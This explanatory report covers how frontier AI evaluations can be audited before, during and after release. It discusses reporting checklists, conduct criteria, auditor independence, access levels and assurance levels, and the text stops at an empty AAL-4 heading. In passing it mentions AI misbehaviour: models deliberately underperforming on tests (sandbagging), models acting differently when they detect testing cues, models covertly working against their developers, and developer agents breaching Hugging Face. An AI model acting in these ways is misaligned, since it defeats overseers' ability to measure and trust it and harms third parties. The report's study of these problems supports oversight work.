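# Auditing frontier AI evaluations before, during and after release

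## What does it mean to audit an AI evaluation?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for bad behaviour, such as lying to users or taking actions nobody asked for. An *evaluation* is one such test or a set of them. To *audit* an evaluation is to examine how the developer designed it, ran it, reported it and used the result, judging each step against explicit criteria set beforehand. The aim is to find out whether the evaluation supports the developer's conclusion, so much of the work can be done without access to the model.

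Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier models as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad suite of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the class as newer models surpass it. They based the definition on capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk.

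### From a test score to a release decision

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks that lets a developer compare models and follow progress over time. In *red-teaming*, people with relevant expertise try by hand to draw out harmful behaviour or get round the model's safeguards. A *human uplift study* measures the difference in success between people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who attempt it without. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry association of large developers, rates automated benchmarks as quick but limited, and expert red-teaming and uplift studies as slower but better evidence of real risk.

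A developer still needs an argument to get from a score to a statement about risk, and the Forum describes three in common use. In a relative capability assessment, the developer shows that a new model scores consistently below an older one that it already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that an attacker would need to cause serious harm and might lack, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and the developer tests whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation, novices work through a simulated version of an attack's core steps, with and without the model. A comparison with an older model is weak evidence if the benchmark does not separate the two models, and a bottleneck assessment can mislead if the experts choose the wrong bottleneck.

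What happens next depends on the developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on which results call for which safeguards or decisions. A framework sets *thresholds*, the levels at which the developer treats a capability as present. For example, in its *o3 and o4-mini system card* of April 2025, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Because neither model reached High, the framework did not require a further report on safeguards, though OpenAI warned that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of that threshold.

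In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model met the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is usually a loop of testing, fixing and retesting between a first test and a final decision.

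Outsiders learn about these evaluations mainly from the *model report*, also called a model card or system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. NPR found that developers can give little detail about how they reached their results.

### The model, the evaluation and the organisation

An outside expert can examine the model directly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, ran its own tests on them and drew its own conclusions. This kind of work helps establish what the model can do, but it does not examine the developer's own test.

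An audit of the evaluation starts with the developer's test. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum calls this "confirmation" and divides it by method. *Replication* means running the same tests again, which can expose coding errors or scores that are sensitive to small changes in wording. *Methodology review* means studying the test's design, for instance to decide whether a hacking exercise measures offensive skill or merely puzzle-solving, but it cannot catch mistakes made while running the test. *Holistic review* means checking the reasoning from the results to the safety claim for faults such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

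The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methodology before the release of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had trained the model further towards misuse to learn whether a malicious actor could push it over the High threshold. METR studied this method and did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. OpenAI only partly met METR's urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to bring out the model's abilities, which evaluators call *elicitation*, but could not check the result against those thresholds.

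An auditor can also assess the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues favour this, and would have auditors examine information security, the company's internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions, with a stated level of assurance for each audit. They want to prevent "abstraction errors", in which someone treats a finding about one component as a finding about the whole. For example, an excellent evaluation does not show that a company manages risk well, because the company may ignore the results.

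One programme can audit both models and the evaluations used to test them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will judge whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. Much of the early criticism concerned access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI keeps a say over which staff some assessors may speak to. OpenAI responded, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards yet exist for such arrangements.

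A developer's test is worth auditing even if outsiders can test the model themselves, because the release decision rests largely on the developer's results and outsiders often cannot produce equivalent ones. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had asked for a methodology review of the gpt-oss experiments because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to run them. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

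One of the biology tests in the o3 report shows how closed the process can be. OpenAI wrote the questions with a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and tested its own models on them. It graded the answers with another of its models, o1-preview, after checking that model's grading against a biosecurity expert's and adjusting it. OpenAI's advisory group then interpreted the results. Nothing here implies bad faith, and the developer may well be the party best equipped to do the work, but a mistake at one step could pass through all the later ones without being reviewed by anyone who had a reason to look for it. OpenAI itself values outside assessors as protection against "self-confirmation". Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer competing on speed and market position has a conflict of interest when it decides how much caution is enough, and that its safety team may come under pressure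 to narrow a test or sign off early.

### A contested result: o3 and o1 in virology

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures practical knowledge of virology, especially the ability to troubleshoot failed laboratory experiments. For its o3 report, OpenAI used an early version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored level with its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a version that required them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored clearly higher. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the two results.

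| | Single-answer form | Multiple-response form |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | SecureBio |
| What the model must do | Pick one correct answer | Select all the correct answers |
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that the tie could reflect saturation, meaning that both models may have reached the highest score the easier form could usefully measure. Simple arithmetic makes it plausible that the format matters. On a question with five options and one right answer, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time. If any combination of options might be right, there are 31 possibilities, and a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The stricter form also magnifies small differences in knowledge. A model that judged each of the five options correctly 81% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right 35% of the time, and one that managed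 85% per option would get it right 44% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this example doesn't estimate either model's knowledge, but it does suggest that a modest improvement could open a gap of nine points.

OpenAI had a fair defence. It disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out on 16 April 2025, so OpenAI could not have followed or disregarded it. OpenAI also did not treat the tie as reassuring. It pointed out that all the models, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the average human baseline of 40%, and it described its evaluation results in general as a "lower bound" on what the models could do.

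Critics could just as fairly answer that a reader of OpenAI's chart would think o3 had made no progress on o1 in this area, and would see no warning against that conclusion. Reed and colleagues, who compared model reports with a published reporting checklist called STREAM, note that OpenAI explained a format change very clearly for another benchmark in the same report. The missing explanation matters most for anyone making a relative capability argument, because two scores of 59% would support the claim that o3 added no risk beyond o1, while scores of 44% and 35% would undermine it. OpenAI did not base its decision on that claim, and the later scores do not show that the harder form would have moved o3 over the High threshold.

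The comparison has its own limits. OpenAI used 350 questions from the early version, and SecureBio gives the size of its test as 322, so the question set changed along with the format. A different organisation also ran the test. If we treat the 350 questions as a random sample of all the questions one might ask, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a real difference could exist even when the scores are equal. Reed and colleagues found no labelled margins for this benchmark in the o3 report.

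What an audit found would have depended on the auditor's method. Replication under OpenAI's own procedure would have produced two scores near 59% and revealed no problem. A methodology reviewer could have noticed that an older model had already beaten the human baseline, which hints that the format was too easy to separate newer models. The harder form still left room for improvement a year later. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a version of GPT-5.5, above every human expert who had taken the test.

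### Before, during and after release

The timing of an audit determines what anyone can do with its findings. A *pre-deployment audit* takes place before release, while the developer can still repeat a test, strengthen safeguards or hold the model back. This stage matters most for a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-120b, because the developer cannot recall copies once people have them. However, the auditor has to work before anyone has seen the model in ordinary use.

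An *in-deployment audit* checks whether the evaluation's conclusions still hold while people are using the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users change their habits. At this stage the developer can still restrict access, add safeguards or test again, but some harm may already have happened.

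A *post-deployment audit* compares the original evaluation with later evidence, such as a repeat test or an incident, to learn whether the evaluation was right and how to design the next one. SecureBio's later scores for o3 and o1 are one example of such evidence. They came too late to inform the decision to release o3, but they are relevant to how developers should use the virology test in future.

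Other writers use these words differently. The Frontier Model Forum uses "post-deployment" to describe monitoring for harm while a model is in use, which is the *in-deployment* stage as defined here. The meaning of "deployment" also varies. OpenAI uses "pre-deployment" for tests before a launch, while Brundage and colleagues count a system as deployed once a company makes it available for economically relevant work, whether to customers or to its own staff. Developers may use a model internally before releasing it to the public, and may never release some models. By the wider definition, an audit in the week before a public launch might take place during deployment.

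The difference matters in practice because a model can cause harm before its public launch. A model used inside a company can already reach code, data and other systems. In July 2026, according to ITPro, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An audit that finishes in time for a public launch may come months too late to inform the decision to let the developer's own staff use the model. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by stating whether the audit is meant to inform the decision on first internal use, release to selected customers, or release to everyone.

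## What criteria can an evaluation be tested against?

An auditor at any of these stages needs criteria written down in advance. No single set is generally accepted, but researchers and government institutes have published several overlapping sets. Their criteria fall into four families. *Design and validity* criteria cover the test itself, such as whether its questions measure the ability that worries the developer. *Conduct* criteria cover how the evaluator ran the test, *reporting* criteria cover what the developer disclosed about it, and *use in decisions* criteria cover what the developer did with the result.

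A developer can meet a criterion in one family and fail its counterpart in another. Suppose a developer has an AI model grade the answers to a biology test and never compares its grades with an expert's. If the developer admits this in the model report and explains why, it has reported the evaluation well but conducted it poorly. Anyone who relies on a checklist therefore needs to know which family it belongs to. STREAM, the most detailed checklist discussed here, covers reporting.

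### What STREAM covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The criteria grew out of an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti for analysing such reports. The three lead authors each extended it separately, drawing on faults they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. The team next took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. To see whether different readers would reach similar grades, the team also had five people score two recent model reports with a near-final version, and clarified the wording afterwards.

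In response to the consultation, McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed criteria that reviewers thought too sensitive to answer in public, and they tried not to add much work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves. This makes it easier for companies to comply with STREAM, but it also means that STREAM leaves out some things an outsider might want to know.

On each criterion, a report earns half a point if it contains everything in the "minimum" and a whole point if it also contains all or most of the "full credit" details. Extra details cannot make up for a gap in the minimum. The table gives one example from each of the six categories.

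| Category (number of criteria) | Example | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | What a score would show | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Size of the test | Number of questions the model faced | If the developer shortened the test, its original length and how the developer chose the questions |
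| Model elicitation (3) | Model version | Which versions the developer tested, with which safeguards, and whether any was identical to the released model | If none was identical, an estimate of the difference in ability |
| Model performance (3) | Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of test runs, with the figures in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph |
| Baseline performance (5) | Conditions for human participants | Time limit and permitted resources | How the evaluator motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question |
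| Results interpretation (5) | Time to think | Some statement of how long safety staff had with the results before release | A rough figure |

No single test is subject to all 28 criteria. Six of the nine criteria on test construction apply only when free-form answers have to be graded, three for human graders and three for an AI grader. Of the five criteria on baselines, three apply if the developer compared the model with people and two apply if it did not. Therefore, 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline.

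**Threat relevance** connects a test to a particular danger. The developer has to describe who might misuse the model, how, and which of the model's abilities would help. In one invented example, a small group of novices with about $15,000 wants to make a dangerous biological agent but lacks laboratory technique. Answering multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a score below the novices' own 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability to help them. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has this ability, so more testing is needed.

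In **test construction**, a developer who departs from the method that a test's designer recommends must acknowledge and justify the change to earn full credit. For example, a developer who used the single-answer form of SecureBio's virology test today would need to explain why. The grading criteria cover who wrote the answer key, whether anyone checked it, and how far graders agreed. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised answers from models of their own family and scored them more generously, which is a good reason to disclose a case like OpenAI's use of o1-preview to grade its newer models.

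The criteria on **elicitation** address an ambiguity in every low score, which may mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't get it to try properly. A report should state which safeguards were active, whether the testers tried to bypass them, and what prompts, tools and computing budget the model had. For **performance**, McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most useful figures, because a model whose typical answer is harmless may occasionally produce a dangerous one. They also want results under altered conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, because reporting these makes it harder to publish only the most flattering run.

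If human participants had too little time or no reason to try hard, the **baseline** will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. If the developer compares its model only with other models, the standard can fall with each generation, since every new model looks acceptable next to a slightly weaker one. The criteria on **interpretation** cover what the developer concluded, what result would have changed that conclusion, and any notable disagreement among staff. They also include a forecast of how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months as people find new ways to use it. For a downloadable model, the forecast should cover the next 12 to 24 months.

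### What a good STREAM score leaves open

Some details, such as a working method for bypassing safeguards, would help an attacker if a developer published them. STREAM lets the developer withhold these without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's statement about what it saw (an *attestation*) in the report. An attestation means that someone other than the developer has seen the details, though the public still has to trust that party. Canadian government guidance in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also calls for clear documentation of an evaluation's purpose and methods, and allows evaluators to withhold sensitive details.

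McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades the report, not the test. A report can comply fully even if its evaluation is "highly flawed", as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. Several criteria give a developer full credit for explaining well why it skipped a step, such as testing under altered conditions or validating its AI grader.

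A careful evaluation can also score low because it is sparsely reported. STREAM counts only what appears in the model report itself, so a developer loses credit for leaving out a human baseline even if the test's designers published one elsewhere. The rule still helps readers, who can easily miss important evidence when it is spread across several documents.

An outside grader also cannot notice everything missing from a report. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as when the developer weighted some questions more heavily than others. If the report does not mention the weighting, the grader has no reason to deduct anything, but an auditor with access to the test code could find the weighting there.

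McCaslin and colleagues intend to revise STREAM as the science develops. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues compared model reports with it.

### Who ran the test, and under what conditions

STREAM has no criterion on who chose the evaluator or who paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to document this kind of context, either separately or as a section of a model report. In that paper, "audit" means a formal evaluation of a model, so an audit card describes an *evaluation* as defined here.

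Three principles apply throughout the card: evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations of their findings. The card then has six features:

- **Who:** the evaluators' expertise and background, in anonymous or aggregate form if privacy requires it.
- **What:** the purpose and scope of the evaluation, including whether anyone will repeat it and what would make it obsolete.
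- **How:** the procedure, and why it sheds light on the ability in question.
- **Access and resources:** how much of the system the evaluators could see, and their time, money and computing power.
- **Integrity:** how the developer or another body selected the evaluators, and who paid them.
- **Review and communication:** whether anyone independent checked the work, and how a reader can request a correction.

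Facts such as SecureBio's single week with GPT-5.5 belong under access and resources because they help readers judge how much the evaluators could reasonably have found. STREAM has no close equivalent to the obsolescence entry. In that entry, an evaluator might write that the results lapse if the developer substantially fine-tunes the model, replaces a component or offers it for a new purpose. A later auditor can then check whether any of these changes has happened.

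Staufer and colleagues derived the card from 25 earlier works on AI evaluation and refined it in interviews with experts. They rated how strongly each work recommended each item. Reporting assumptions was a central argument in 23 of the works, while 14 did not mention selection or payment. The integrity feature therefore has less support in these works than the other features, even though a conflict of interest is among the first things an outsider would ask about.

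Like STREAM, the card is about disclosure. When Staufer and colleagues graded existing reports, a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and justifying the lack of review.

### Criteria for the test itself

A developer could complete both documents perfectly for a bad test, so an auditor has to look elsewhere for criteria on design and conduct. One source is *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which Paskov, Byun, Wei and Webster wrote for RAND, a US research organisation. (GPAI means general-purpose AI.) McCaslin and colleagues describe the paper as a checklist for *conducting* rigorous evaluations. They also rely on it for several of their own points, including that a test needs enough questions and that ambiguous answer keys can do damage. The paper's items on reporting include registering the analysis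 plan in advance, specifying the prompting techniques and computing budget, and giving scores for comparison.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST asked readers which were established and which were still emerging, so an auditor should be careful about treating every item as settled.

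The second government text comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a preliminary list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, as reported in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network published a fuller document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It builds on NIST's work, which the network still cited as an initial draft, and gives outside evaluators more specific advice on elicitation.

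#### Design and validity

Evaluators should first state why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, which the network calls the *measurement construct*. They should then explain why the chosen tasks capture it. This can be hard, as it is for DualChem, a new chemistry benchmark that asks a model 600 questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a researcher at Scale AI said that the team wanted to study how much a novice gains from using a model. (CAISSI is the new name of the NIST centre behind AI 800-2.) A correct answer shows that the model has useful knowledge, but not that a novice could follow the answer or would have failed without it. An auditor would look for evidence on both points.

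A test that is valid in principle can still be useless for the model being tested. The network advises evaluators to check for saturation and for contamination, where a model has already seen the questions or similar ones in training. Keeping questions private, as Scale AI did with DualChem, reduces contamination but makes the questions harder for outsiders to inspect.

The network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means the result should not come from a flaw in the set-up, should hold outside the test, and should recur when someone repeats the evaluation. Not every goal can become a criterion of this kind because, according to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a general standard on AI testing, evaluators cannot define some requirements precisely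 enough to test them.

#### Conduct

Evaluators usually adjust prompts and settings until a model performs well. The network considers it one of the most common and serious mistakes to use the same questions for tuning and for the final score, because the settings may work only on those questions. It suggests dividing a test into a handful of questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

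This protection makes scores less precise. On a test with 322 questions, the size of SecureBio's virology test, the final set would have between 64 and 97. For a score near 50%, the margin of error would grow from about five percentage points on the full test to between ten and twelve. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. An auditor should therefore check both the separation and the size of the final set, since a developer can achieve one by sacrificing the other.

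The scoring rule needs similar care. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at every question, each with a 30% chance of success. Its average score will be about 30%. If the evaluator counts a question as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score is 83%, and if at least three must succeed, it is 16%. All three figures are accurate, but the highest most closely reflects what an attacker could achieve by retrying and recognising a good answer, while the average better describes ordinary use. The network recommends choosing the rule to suit the evaluation's purpose and documenting the choice.

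Many errors in how an evaluation is run cannot be detected from the final score. A model may find the answers online or in a file left in the test environment. It may behave differently because it has detected cues that it is being tested, even if its output never mentions them. The company hosting the model may run a less capable version. Some of these errors raise the score and others lower it, so an auditor cannot assume that a flawed test at least erred on the side of caution.

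Finding such problems requires reading the records. The network recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of what the model received and produced, what the AI grader did, and which model version, code and settings they used. It also recommends small trial runs before the full test. Logging may be the most valuable of these practices for an auditor, who can use the logs long after the test to check how it was conducted.

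#### Gaps in the guidance

The network's document covers existing automated tests. It does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, and it excludes red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agent tests as a priority for the network's next guidance.

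For uplift studies, the network refers evaluators to the RAND document. McCaslin and colleagues do not consider STREAM sufficient for these studies, and offer provisional advice based on interviews with people who had run them. An uplift study may have participants make a harmless substitute for a dangerous agent, or may last days when a real attacker could practise for months. The study's report should explain how the task was chosen and how such differences affect the conclusion. In November 2026, NIST released a first draft of its own guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for super intelligence), for comment until 22 February 2027.

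### From a result to a decision

The fourth family has the fewest published criteria. The French institute INESIA, whose advice UK AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. If no possible score would have changed the release, the evaluation played no part in the decision, even if the developer ran it well.

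STREAM's criteria on interpretation help an auditor to check this, especially the one on what would have changed the developer's conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary developer who moves a model into a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
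- Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing finds a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that a safe release needs stronger safeguards.

An auditor can apply such a rule to the results to check whether the developer followed it. Whether the rule is sensible is a separate question about its design. Under this rule, a model that tripled novices' success and defeated every expert would stay in the lower tier if the other three conditions did not hold.

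The imaginary developer also gave the rule to two government institutes before testing began. This is *pre-registration*, and it prevents a developer from moving a threshold after seeing the score. The developer may still change its interpretation if something unexpected comes up, but it must disclose the change. Without a copy held outside the company, an assessor can't confirm what the thresholds were or when the company set them, as was the case for METR with gpt-oss.

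### What an auditor can check at each stage

Some criteria are open to checking at only one point in a model's life, and others take a different form as time passes.

| Family | Before release | While the model is in use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and validity | Fit between test and threat; pre-registration of thresholds and analysis | Whether real users and tasks resemble the test conditions | Whether the scores predicted later results |
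| Conduct | Elicitation effort, separation of tuning and final questions, errors in the logs | Whether the model and safeguards in use match the ones in the test | Fresh analysis of old logs; repeat tests with better methods |
| Reporting | Accuracy of the draft report against the logs; attestations for sensitive details | Whether the report still describes the current model | Whether the developer corrected errors and omissions |
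| Use in decisions | Whether the developer followed its own rule and allowed enough time | Whether promised safeguards are working; whether an expiry condition has arisen | Whether the decision and its forecasts held up |

Pre-registration has the strictest deadline. A later auditor can confirm that a dated record exists, but nobody can create one once the developer has seen the scores. The auditor or another outsider therefore needs the thresholds before the first test run, which may be weeks before a draft report exists. The network goes further, saying it is good practice to approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before evaluators gain access to the model.

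Before release, an auditor can only partly check whether the tested model will match the one in use. The developer can state that it tested the final version, and the auditor can compare version records. But the auditor has to examine the running system to see whether users receive that version and the tested safeguards, and the answer may change with the next update. NIST notes more generally that evaluation results are time-bound, partly because an AI system's surroundings change even when the system does not.

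Predictive success takes the longest to check, and how well an auditor can check it depends on what the developer was willing to predict. A statement that a model falls below a threshold gives a later auditor little to test. One of the example forecasts in STREAM is much easier to test: users will improve the model's performance on most chemical and biological tasks by a factor of about 1.3 within three to four months of release. Four months after release, an auditor can repeat the tests with the best methods then available and see whether the forecast was right.

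## Who can audit an evaluation, with what access and at whose expense?

The people with the most access to a developer's evaluation are usually people the developer employs, pays or invites in. Each candidate auditor gives up some access or some independence to get more of the other.

### The candidate auditors

A developer's own **internal audit team** starts with the best access, since it can read the test code and logs and question the staff who ran the test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes internal teams doing the assessments and third parties confirming or supplementing them "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues accept that some internal auditors work separately from the product teams, but don't think this makes the auditors' findings credible to outsiders. They point to groupthink in close-knit teams, and to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a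 manufacturer certify its own work. An internal team can still catch a coding error or a mislabelled chart more cheaply than anyone else.

Most private evaluators are specialised non-profits. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models, SecureBio on biology, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internals. They know their subjects well, but few could examine a whole company alone. They rely on philanthropy and payments from developers, and they also need developers to give them access. Because developers grant access voluntarily, an evaluator may worry that a developer will refuse it access after a harsh report. This concern applies even to an evaluator funded entirely by donations.

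**Commercial firms** include accountants, law firms, security testers and companies that build AI tests. The larger ones have staff, procedures and long experience of handling confidential records. Brundage and colleagues suggest pairing them with AI specialists under one lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. The danger is that these firms also have other services to sell. Arthur Andersen received about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting to it before Enron collapsed. A commercial arrangement can also leave the developer in control of the findings. When Scale AI became the first independent model evaluator for the US government's AI institute, it said developers could test with it and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. This encourages developers to have their models tested but also lets them withhold bad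 results.

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees. Testing by the British and American institutes has found safety problems that developers fixed before release. However, governments struggle to match private salaries and to keep up with the technology, and they too have relied on developers' consent for early access. A government may also prefer one result for political reasons. Brundage and colleagues therefore want private auditors to do most of the auditing while public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligence.

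### What the auditor gets to see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that people often lump together as "access": access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

- **AL1:** *black-box* access, meaning that the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built and tested it.
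- **AL2:** *grey-box* access, which adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, with substantial information.
- **AL3:** *white-box* access, which adds the full internals and the ability to train the model further, with comprehensive information.

They think AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a case where the release decision depends on the evaluation. They also think the three levels correspond to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice, which does not define those standards concretely.

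Full access to a model does not give an auditor the developer's logs. Brundage and colleagues class access to logs, documents, source code and similar material as "outside-the-box", and found at the start of 2026 that outsiders' access to source code and internal evaluation results was still highly limited. Outside evaluators can also be short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

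Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. A version with its safeguards removed could help a malicious evaluator mount a cyberattack, and an assessor who works for several developers could pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with tools other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Newer technical methods are less mature. OpenMined has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK institute that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small models outside commercial use. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, expects access to become harder as developers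 tighten security.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise the company would benefit from the missing evidence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different grounds for confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). An AAL describes how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas the ALs above describe what an evaluator can see. Brundage and colleagues give the cost estimates below "with very high uncertainty", and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

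| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a small number of months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if significant investment began soon |
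| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

#### AAL-1

The auditor can query several versions of one system, switch some safeguards on and off, and read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The company also supplies some internal documents and formal statements. The auditor runs private tests, does a little red-teaming, reads the documents and interviews key staff about who makes decisions.

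This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. It can't reveal abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would bring out, practices that differ from the paperwork, or anything the company conceals. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion, like SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5, is about the model and not the developer's own test.

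An AAL-1 audit can examine the developer's reasoning too. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from its models among the first audits at this level. METR studied Anthropic's methodology and evidence, and read an unredacted version of a safety document so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

#### AAL-2

At this level and above, the auditor **reproduces a sample of the developer's own evaluations** to check that the developer ran them as described. The auditor also gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, and records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews staff across several departments. The auditor can compare statistical signatures to check that the tested model is the one in use, and also looks for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

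An AAL-2 audit can expose negligence, selective reporting of favourable results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas it covers. The auditor would typically report that it reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor still has to assume that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so hidden systems and sophisticated fraud may go undetected.

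An auditor who repeats only a sample of evaluations can easily miss the faulty ones. Suppose a developer ran 20 evaluations, two of them faulty, and the auditor picks five at random to repeat. Even if repeating a faulty evaluation always exposes the fault, the auditor has about a 55% chance of missing both. Repeating ten would cut this to about 24%. An auditor can improve these odds by choosing the evaluations that matter most to the release decision.

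#### AAL-3

The auditor now has white-box access to every model, may examine any system or decision, and stays for years. Automated monitoring covers the models' behaviour, their deployment and the company's computing use. The auditor also follows major decisions as the company makes them. For an evaluation, this should let the auditor see the abandoned test runs as well as the published ones.

The auditor should be able to detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. A typical conclusion would be that computing records show no hidden run above an agreed size. The audit would still be vulnerable to compromised monitoring equipment or hardware, and to collusion among several parties. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor.

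#### AAL-4

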